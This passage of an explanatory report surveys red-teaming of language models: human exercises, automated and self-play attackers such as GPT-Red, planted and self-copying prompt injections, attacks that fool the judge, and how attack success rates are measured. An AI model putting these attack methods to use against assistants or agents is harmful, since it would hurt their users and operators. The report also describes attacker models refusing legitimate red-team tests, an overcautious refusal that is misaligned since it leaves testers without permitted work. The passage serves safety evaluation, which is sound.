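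The study had no human participants, so it does not show that people would respond to the instructions similarly. The results for examples and definitions are also weaker than the number of attacks suggests, because they come from comparing five original instructions that had or lacked these features, and other differences between the five could explain the gaps. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions largely determine which risks an exercise covers, but their simulation measured how often attacks worked, and an exercise could have a high success rate while repeatedly finding the same harm. The absence of code attacks in Anthropic's exercise is more direct evidence about coverage, though it is only one case.

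Organisers can limit the problem by giving red-teamers assigned targets, as STAR does, along with time to explore freely. NIST asked its red-teamers afterwards whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario. Feffer and colleagues also want organisers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them when the full text could help attackers.

### Who takes part

A large red team can still depend on a small share of its members. About 50 of Anthropic's roughly 300 crowdworkers made around 80 percent of the attacks. Adjusting for this did not significantly change the researchers' comparison of the models, but it could not reveal attacks that a different group would have thought of. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 82 percent were white and about two thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population.

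STAR tested whether attacks work better when the tester belongs to the group being targeted. Group members carried out half of the attacks and outsiders carried out the rest, and their success did not differ significantly. This may be because the instructions already told everyone which group to target. In an open exercise, a tester's background could matter more because it could influence which groups they think to target.

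Matching made a clearer difference among the annotators who judged the conversations. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that chance could explain. The combined result for the two rules is less certain because STAR reports 45 percent for group members but gives two different figures for outsiders, 30 and 39 percent. Neither fits well with the 41 percent for each rule separately. The evidence for matching is therefore strongest for judging hate speech, and it is limited to English, the only language STAR tested.

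Testing in more languages is another remedy for narrow recruitment. In Singapore's 2024 exercise, 69.4 percent of the successful attacks at the in-person event were in regional languages and the rest were in English. This suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, but the figure is not a failure rate, and the testers' fluency also affected it.

Singapore ran another exercise in 2026, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract the data from an application in English, while the same application disclosed it immediately in Khmer. This is a single example, and experience gained in one language could have helped in the other.

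### Disagreement over what counts as harm

Anthropic had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks from its 2022 exercise. Agreement among the reviewers and the original testers was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure. It rose to as much as 0.55 when they also left out the testers' ratings of their own attacks, so those ratings evidently accounted for some of the disagreement.

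*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a NIST pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations. Across all the testing methods, annotators made 741 initial judgments on whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of them (15 percent) they could not decide. A success rate that counted these cases as safe, or left them out without saying so, would hide this uncertainty.

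IMDA wrote a guide to borderline cases and trained its annotators to use it. They accepted 1,335 of 2,209 submissions from the in-person event and 1,887 of 3,104 from the online one, about 60 percent each time. An exercise that accepted every submission without checking it might therefore overstate the number of failures. A guide makes judgments more consistent, but someone still has to decide what a society considers offensive, so IMDA recommends consulting people in each country when writing the guide.

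In STAR, two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating. Agreement across all the ratings was still only about 0.5 on a similar scale. Some disagreements came from unclear instructions that organisers could fix, such as whether a fictional story could break a rule, while others reflected differences in values. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings because a majority vote can hide the views of the people most affected.

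### Poor repeatability

Two red teams can find different failures in the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results can depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attacks they make and which tools the model can use. Randomness in the model's responses also affects results. In Singapore's 2026 exercise, the same prompt failed to extract an application's data on one occasion and succeeded on another.

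Repeating a successful prompt many times doesn't show whether another team would have found it. STAR's structured instructions make this easier to test because another team can use the same mix of rules, topics and target groups. NIST's September 2026 manual for planning exercises like its pilot should also make the methods easier to copy. Organisers would still need to run two teams independently on the same plan and compare their findings to learn how repeatable the search is.

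### Cost and distress

The labour is expensive even at low wages. Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, 38,961 attacks would cost about $58,000 to $74,000, not counting pay for reviewers or staff. Paying by the task also encouraged some workers to reuse one sentence with a few words changed. STAR paid for time instead, which removed the incentive to rush.

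The DEF CON organisers saved time with quick first checks, and they recommend favouring people with a record of good reports. That would reduce the judges' workload, but it could also shut out newcomers, such as a lawyer who has never entered a hacking contest. IMDA is looking for ways to automate more of its testing because the search and the annotation take so many people.

Red-teaming can also harm the people who do it, since they have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. Anthropic warned its workers in advance and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers could preview a harmful conversation and skip it, and had a shared chat channel for support. In surveys, they reported mostly positive feelings. But the reviewers' survey was optional, so it may have missed some who found the work upsetting.

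When organisers seek better judges by asking members of a minority to assess hate speech against their own group, they expose those people to more of it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support, and STAR included rest periods and ways to opt out. Automation reduces some of the exposure but does not end it. Feffer and colleagues used no human testers, yet still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the results.

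### No record of what was left unsearched

A report that lists only failures does not show which areas the testers ignored. OpenAI acknowledged that its early work on GPT-4 did not comprehensively evaluate all possible risks. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers publish which versions they tested, when, for what harms and with what kinds of testers, which can make such gaps easier to see. A complete log would also include the failed attacks. If the furniture retailer's log showed that 580 of its 600 conversations were in English and none were about warranty claims, the staff would know to test other languages and warranty claims next.

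Planning the attacks in advance makes gaps easier to measure. Because STAR assigned combinations of race and gender, its researchers could see that too few attacks were aimed at non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. They had not recruited enough people from those groups. The plan also helped them find that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a pattern that separate tests for race and gender could have missed. But a plan only shows gaps in the categories it includes. STAR's assigned groups did not include age, religion or disability, so even an equal number of attacks on each group would not mean that testers had covered those areas.

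### Turning findings into test items

Human red-teaming is expensive, but developers can get more value from it by turning the findings into a fixed test. OpenAI's staff first decide whether a reply broke an existing policy or they need a new one. They then use the testers' prompts as starting points and choose a rule or model to judge the answers. After testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's protections, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like theirs. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused these prompts or rewrote them safely. OpenAI could repeat this test on later versions without bringing the testers back.

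In the fixed version, the tester can't respond to what the new model says. The third message in a saved conversation answers what the old model said after the second, so it may make no sense if a new model says something else. IMDA wanted to build benchmarks from its results, so it avoided this problem by using scoring that favoured single prompts. In the in-person event, 86.1 percent of the successful attacks needed only one message. The scoring encouraged this result, and a benchmark built from those attacks will reveal little about failures that develop over a long conversation.

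Saving only successful attacks can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose testers try 100 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 30 percent chance of causing a failure. About 30 will work and become test items. If the developer runs those 30 once more on the same model, only about nine will cause a failure. The developer should therefore run each saved prompt many times on the old model and use that failure rate as the baseline for the new one.

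A fixed test may also be too easy, even when the scoring is sound. Anthropic had found that placing 14 examples of good conversations before a user's message made its models less toxic on standard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. But when crowdworkers attacked the models in 2022, those examples gave no clear protection compared with a model without them. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the standard prompts were less hostile than those of a live attacker.

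## How automated red-teaming works and where it fails

Automated red-teaming replaces the human attacker with software that works in a loop. The attacker, usually a language model, receives a goal and writes a prompt. The target, which is the model under test, replies. A judge decides whether the reply achieved the goal, and the attacker uses that result to write its next prompt.

Suppose the furniture retailer wants to know whether anyone can get its agent to disclose another customer's address. An attacking model opens a conversation, reads the agent's refusal and tries a different approach, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon. A short program judges each reply by checking it for the address on file. Replaying the human red team's saved conversations would show only whether an old failure still occurs, while the attacking model can search for a way around the fix for it.

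### From written questions to trained attackers

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one model to write questions, a second to answer them and a classifier to label the answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions. From a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions, it produced 500,000, of which 18,444 (3.7 percent) drew an offensive reply.

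This version did not learn from the chatbot's replies. The researchers then tried three ways of using the successful questions: putting them into the attacker's prompt as examples, training the attacker to imitate them, and training it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With reinforcement learning, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of its questions contained the same word because it kept reusing one hypothetical scenario that worked.

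Perez and colleagues looked for other harms by changing the attacker's instructions and the detector. They found that the chatbot recited private training data and gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

Suppose an automated attacker can use role-play, which works 90 percent of the time, or a fake technical message, which works 60 percent of the time. If its only reward is its success rate, it scores 0.9 by always using role-play and 0.75 by alternating between the two. Training therefore pushes it towards role-play alone, although the fake message exposes a separate weakness that the developer would want to fix.

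Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, found that making the attacker's output more random barely increased the variety of its prompts, because it could still cycle through a small set of dissimilar ones. Keeping the attacker closer to the model it started from gave more variety but made its attacks much less effective. They added a reward for novelty, based on how much each prompt differs from all earlier ones in word sequences and meaning.

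In the example, heavy use might reduce role-play's novelty score to 0.1 while the fake message still scores 0.8. Adding success and novelty gives 1.0 for role-play and 1.4 for the fake message, so training favours the fake message until its novelty score falls too. In tests on small models, this kind of reward produced more varied prompts that were at least as effective as those from earlier methods. However, *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past prompts can encourage variety at first but work less well as training continues.

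Novelty can also be superficial. An attacker might ask about ten different crimes, each time in the form of a satirical newspaper column. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) therefore treated goals and tactics separately. A language model first produced thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. During training, the attacker made five attempts at each goal and received a larger reward when an attempt differed in style from the previous ones. To measure style, the researchers converted each attack into numbers that represent its meaning and removed the part associated with the goals. They also penalized long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks seem different by adding irrelevant text.

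The table shows the results of attempts to get unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. Higher variety scores mean the attacks were less alike.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward from Hong and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt each in training | 0.89 | 0.31 |
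| Separate goals, five attempts and a style reward | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The last method produces much more varied attacks but succeeds somewhat less often. Its success rate of 0.79 counts any reply that OpenAI's general moderation filter flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked instead whether the attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the rate was only about 0.03. The attacker had mostly learned to trigger the filter without pursuing those goals. The measure of variety was also imperfect, since attacks from the earlier novelty method scored fairly well on it even though people found them very similar.

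The goals mattered more in a second experiment, on prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override those of the user or developer. The attacker planted them in web pages and other material that the target read. No general filter can recognise a successful injection, so the experiment measured success only with the question written for each goal. The full method succeeded 35 percent of the time.

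### Searching on a fixed budget

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, put the requirement for variety into the definition of the search. Their software looks for the set of prompts with the highest total vulnerability score, subject to three limits:

number of prompts ≤ 1,000

diversity ≥ 0.7

coverage ≥ 0.8

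Diversity measures how much the prompts differ from one another. Coverage is the share of six harm categories, such as data theft and misuse of tools, in which at least one prompt scores above a set threshold. A search has to find failures in at least five categories, because four would give a coverage of only 0.67.

The software uses a language model to write new prompts based on a curated set of examples. It then changes the prompts' wording, structure or context, and keeps the versions that score higher or add something new. The researchers tested it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and removed the limits one at a time.

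| Limits in force | Confirmed failures | Categories covered | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| No diversity limit | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage limit | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |
| No limit on prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 | 0.83 |

Without the coverage limit, the prompts were almost as diverse as before, but the failures fell into only two categories. An attacker can therefore vary its prompts widely and still miss most kinds of harm. Removing the limit on prompts added five failures but reduced the yield from 4.7 to 1.1 failures per 100 prompts, which implies a search of about 4,700 prompts.

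### Training attackers and defenders together

An attacker that trains against an unchanging target may learn only that target's weaknesses. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red with self-play, in which the attacker and defenders improve by competing with each other. GPT‑Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

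In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as answering an email or editing code. GPT‑Red receives a goal, such as making the defender send out private data, and may write in only one place, such as a search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. If the attack breaks the rules, software rejects it and GPT‑Red receives no reward. Otherwise, the software inserts the attack and the defender continues its task.

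GPT‑Red earns a reward if its attack achieves its goal, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Requiring the defender to complete the task, like AgentDojo's check on ordinary tasks, stops it from winning by ignoring everything it reads. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.6 on GPT‑Red's attacks, tested it for unnecessary refusals, and found no loss of normal capabilities.

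Training against several defenders also pushes GPT‑Red to vary its attacks, because each defender has different weaknesses. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attack. When OpenAI trained an early version against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. In a smaller experiment, defenders became more robust when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they trained against a fixed one.

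GPT‑Red later found successful attacks in more scenarios than human red-teamers had in a 2025 competition. It also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

### The fall in failures, and whom it applies to

OpenAI used GPT‑Red to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. For one set of attacks, it trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Less powerful predecessors of GPT‑Red had contributed to earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper and GPT-5.3 according to its announcement.

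On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The table shows that its failure rate varies greatly with the attacks used. The row on GPT‑Red's strongest attacks comes from MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's publications.

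| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| New GPT‑Red attacks in the scenarios of the 2025 competition | Below 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning | Below 10%, from over 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| Some of GPT‑Red's strongest attacks | Below 23%, from over 90% on GPT-5 |
| Attacks, datasets and types of task kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

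Some of the failures in the last row may be grading errors, and OpenAI chose difficult attacks for that test. Even so, the 0.05 percent shows only that GPT-5.6 resists direct injections from the attacker that helped train it. An attacker that uses different methods might succeed much more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8 percent of "stronger" injections succeed and notes that many would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

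OpenAI also replayed human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, and none worked on GPT-5.6 after a person corrected one grading mistake. The replay adds evidence from a different source of attacks, but the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. A harder test would give new attackers, human or automated, time to study the model.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the results come from OpenAI's own evaluation framework and still need independent testing. Outside testers have found weaknesses in GPT-5.6, but under a different threat model, in which the user is the attacker. Forkast reports that the UK government's AI safety institute found universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, and that these allowed long tasks that involved finding and exploiting software flaws. These findings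 neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's results on planted instructions. To test its separate defences against jailbreaks, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal ones, alongside work by human experts.

### Attacks that fool the judge

An attacker's reward depends on the judge's verdict, so the attacker can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes as well as the target's. For example, if the retailer's attacking model finds a customer's address in the test files, it can put the address in a message and ask the agent to repeat it. The judge would then record a leak, even though the agent disclosed nothing new.

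OpenAI's attackers found similar loopholes. In one training task, the defender's instructions banned emojis and other symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI now uses programs and language models to reject invalid attacks. In tasks about harmful requests, it also rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation or a similar change.

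Using a language model as the judge does not remove the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges' verdicts on attack results with human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Developers usually check judges on ordinary replies, but attacks can produce very unusual ones. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that adding long, specially optimised text could substantially raise a judge's scores, and that how well a judge resisted manipulation depended heavily on its instructions and underlying model.

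People can remove false successes by reviewing the attacks that the judge marked as successful. Harmful replies that the judge misses are harder to find, since nobody has a reason to read them. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful, which catches more of these replies but creates more false alarms.

Even a confirmed failure can have a misleading label. In one "data exfiltration" case that Wei and colleagues describe, the model gave realistic personal details that it had apparently made up. Invented details can still mislead people, but a developer would need a different fix for them than for a leak of real data.

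### Attackers that refuse the work

A model with strong safety training may refuse to write attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that chooses and runs attacks for a human operator. The agent carried out 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. But Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the study of the agent, said it sometimes refused legitimate tests because the model behind it classified the operator's goal as harmful. Leading models refuse such tests on subjects like self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, where testing matters most.

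An attacker model's refusals to write attacks can make a target look safer than it is. Suppose the attacker refuses 90 of 100 goals about self-harm and fails at the other ten. A report of "no successes on 100 goals" would hide that the target faced attacks on only ten. Testers should count the attacker's refusals separately from its failed attacks.

The usual solution is to use a less restricted model as the attacker. Dreadnode used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge, which avoided the refusals, but any blind spot in the model could affect both the attacks and the judging. Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety training. OpenAI keeps GPT‑Red internal because an attacker that refuses nothing would also be useful to criminals.

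### Harms that nobody specified

The loop searches for the kinds of failure that its goals and judge describe. Many methods rewrite a list of harmful requests, and Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoRed* that the results stay close in meaning to the originals. They instead had a model write requests from the viewpoints of many invented people, then selected the 820 prompts with the highest predicted success against six smaller models. Those prompts drew harmful replies from GPT-4o 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for the requests in StrongREJECT. Because the prompts were selected this way, the gap does not show how much the invented people contributed.

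GPT‑Red has had less training on long conversations, images and requests for forbidden content than on other prompt injections. People still find attacks it misses, according to MIT Technology Review, and OpenAI sometimes gives GPT‑Red one of these attacks and asks it to produce every variation.

Giving attackers a new goal can also reveal a danger that earlier searches did not target. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI began requiring injections to make the target repeat them somewhere others could read them, such as in an outgoing email. The attackers then found injections that copy themselves from message to message or into files, like a computer worm. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw these injections only in simulations and plans to train future models to resist them.

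## What an attack success rate measures

OpenAI's failure rates for GPT-5.6, which ran from 0.05 percent to almost 50 percent, are also attack success rates, since an attack succeeds when the model fails. An attack success rate depends as much on the attacker, the judge and the rules of the test as on the model.

The name is also misleading because most published rates count goals, not attacks. If a tester makes 50 attempts to get one customer's address and only the last one works, the usual method records one goal achieved out of one.

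### Four choices behind every rate

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a Microsoft team treats the rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates how future patients would fare. The quantity it estimates is the probability that an attack would achieve a goal of a certain kind. Testers define that quantity through four choices:

- the goals, meaning the kinds of harmful request from which they take their sample
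- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can change, and how the target is set up
- the success criterion, which says what a reply must contain to count
- the way they combine several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure

The team sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the rates must measure comparable quantities, a condition the team calls conceptual coherence. If one medical trial reports survival after two years and another after three, even a huge number of patients would not make the comparison fair. Second, each rate must validly measure its own quantity, so the requests have to be as harmful as the tester claims and the judge has to apply the criterion accurately. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, an earlier workshop paper by the team (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), was stricter and advised in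 general against comparing these rates across time, settings or systems.

Test conditions alone can greatly change an attack success rate. According to figures VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards. The same attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

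An attack's success rate also depends on the attacker's preparation. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but NIST reports that the success rate rose sharply once testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model.

### Several rates from the same results

Suppose the furniture retailer's attacking model tries each of three prompts once on each of ten goals. Prompt A works on goals 1, 2 and 3, prompt B works on goals 3 and 4, and prompt C works on goal 5. Six of the 30 attempts work, so the success rate across all attempts is 20 percent. The best single prompt has a rate of 30 percent. At least one prompt works on five of the ten goals, so the retailer could also report 50 percent.

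The differences can be much larger in practice. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack with 36 settings on 100 harmful requests to the small open model Mistral-7B. The best setting succeeded on 81 percent of the requests and the average setting on 16 percent. For every request, at least one setting succeeded.

A developer who wants to know which requests are exposed needs the last figure, but that figure is based on 36 attempts at each request. The average is a better measure of how the attack performs when nobody has tuned it to the target. Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish all three figures and the settings they tried.

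### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose every attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 60 percent with 90 attempts and 98 percent with 392, even though the model is equally vulnerable on every attempt.

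The formula describes a single goal, and putting an average p into it can badly overstate the success rate for a set of goals. Say half the goals have a p of 0.02 and the other half are impossible. The average is still 0.01, but after 392 attempts the attacker will have achieved only about half the goals.

Published results show the same pattern. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 3.1 percent for one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.0 percent within 15 attempts. With p = 0.031, the formula predicts 38 percent for 15 attempts, so some of the test cases were probably much harder than others. Claude Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, a tenth of Sol's. Comparing it with Sol's single-attempt rate would make the two models look fairly close.

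Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow each goal its own probability of success. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and fit it to the results of a small number of attempts, n. They can then predict the rate for a larger number, N:

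share of goals still unachieved at N ≈ share unachieved at n × (n/N)^α.

The fitted value α is small when many goals are close to impossible. If 40 percent of goals are still unachieved after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20 percent should still be unachieved after 1,000. In tests, predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on only 100 attempts, were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

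Feng and colleagues also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks therefore holds only for the number of attempts at which it was measured.

### A comparison of 392 responses with one

The main example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* is a published test of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

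Generation Exploitation was tested on 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient was tested on one response per request. A request with only a 1 percent chance of success per response would almost certainly succeed at least once in 392. The success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 therefore estimate different quantities, and the gap between them does not show which method is stronger. Generation Exploitation might still do better in a fair test. The Microsoft team suggests giving Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 chances as well, using the prompts it produces during its 500 steps of optimisation.

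Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, the Microsoft team collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, which make the model's choice of words most random. The chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose much more clearly with temperature.

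Both results can be true because the same average can come from different patterns. Suppose a request counts as a success if any of its responses succeeds. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 20 percent whether each request gets one response or 49. If each request succeeds a fifth of the time, the rate rises from 20 percent with one response to nearly 100 percent with 49. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second pattern by giving more requests a small chance of success.

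Repeating a request can therefore succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. The team took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 attack methods by Chu and colleagues and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 percent on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60 percent. The figures are only roughly comparable because the team used a different judge from Chu and colleagues. The model dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how often repetition works on current models.

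In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 other requests 100 times each on the same model, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The success rate was 100 percent when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 50 percent when a language model judged the replies. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42 percent. Repetition got some harmful replies from this model, but the measured size of the effect depended heavily on how the replies were judged.

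The number of attempts also changed a ranking in their study. On the open model Vicuna, a method called DeepInception had a success rate of 32 percent with one response per request, and a rewriting method had 64 percent with up to 25 responses. When both were limited to five responses, DeepInception rose to 66 percent and rewriting fell to 16 percent. The lower limit also reduced the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

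### How the judge's mistakes change the rate

Even with the same goals and the same number of attempts, two rates can differ because the judge makes different mistakes. Let a be the true share of replies that meet the success criterion. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The judge's count then includes TPR × a from the real successes and FPR × (1 − a) from the failures, so

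expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The table applies this to 100 replies from each of two equally vulnerable systems. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge counts | 45 (TPR 0.90) | 38 (TPR 0.76) |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 15 (FPR 0.30) | 8 (FPR 0.16) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
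| Reported rate | 0.60 | 0.46 |

System A appears 14 points more vulnerable, but the whole difference comes from the judge. This can happen even when the same judge scores both systems and is equally accurate overall on each.

False positives inflate the measured success rate most when attacks rarely work. If System A's true rate were 2 percent, a judge with the same error rates would produce a measured rate of about 31 percent.

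A tester who knows the error rates can turn the formula around:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a sample of replies also labelled by people, and giving a margin of error for the corrected result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the original formula to pass marks. If a developer will accept a true failure rate of 5 percent, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, the limit for the measured rate should be 14 percent, before any allowance for uncertainty.

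A quicker correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of the successes it counts that are real. For System A this gives 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the five successes the judge missed. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that this correction suits specially trained classifiers, which tended to count too many successes, but does not help when the judge is a general language model, because those mainly missed real successes.

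A judge can have high accuracy but poor precision. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on the same human-labelled replies. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark correctly classified 85.5 percent of the 330 replies in one dataset, but only 64.7 percent of the replies it marked as successful attacks really were. The dataset contained 73 successful attacks, so a judge that marked every reply as a failure would have been right 78 percent of the time. JADES, the best judge in the study, breaks each request into smaller questions. It wrongly marked 3.9 percent of the failed attacks as successful.

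Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of models or attacks. In a case the Microsoft team cites, an attack succeeded on 24 percent of goals with Claude Haiku and 40 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a set of rules judged the replies, but on 64 and 36 percent when a language model judged them. Nguyen and colleagues found that, of eight attack methods, translating requests into less common languages ranked first, at 96.0 percent, when replies were checked against a list of refusal phrases, and last, at 2.7 percent, when a language model judged them. Of 50 of these replies that they examined, 31 translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

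Repeated attempts make false positives more serious because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of failed replies and an attacker makes 50 attempts at each goal, the tester would report a success rate of 39.5 percent even if no attack had worked (the repeated-attempt formula gives 1 − 0.99^50).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after a correction for precision. The correction is approximate because people labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged. The researchers recommend collecting several apparent successes for each goal before counting it as achieved.

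### Harmful requests that are harmless

A test whose requests are not harmful is flawed even if its judge is perfect. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, to break the usage policies of large AI providers. With no attack and one response per request, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 31 percent of them and Vicuna 7B answered 52 percent. The rate reached 80 to 94 percent in some categories.

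The Microsoft team read the requests and found many that no reasonable interpretation of the policies would forbid, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work and a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model behaves properly when it answers these requests, but the test counts the answers against it.

The team examined each of the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. It judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly acceptable. Many ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign messages, without naming a candidate or topic. Llama 3 responded to some of these by asking for details. If a model refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine, a judge that counted every answer would give an attack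 success rate of 90 percent.

Chu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's models were especially vulnerable in this category, with attack success rates above 80 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The requests do not support that conclusion. The team did not classify the other 150 requests individually, so the share of harmless requests in the full set is unknown. The team's own figure of 83 percent for repeated requests has the same weakness because it comes from the same set.

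Comparing attack success rates across categories can mislead even when every request is harmful. If the crime requests are blunt and the hate speech requests are subtle, a model may refuse more of the crime requests only because they are easier to recognise as harmful. The comparison would be more meaningful if testers drew both groups from real use, because the rates would then measure how often the model complies with requests people actually make.

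### Why a search for failures needs less

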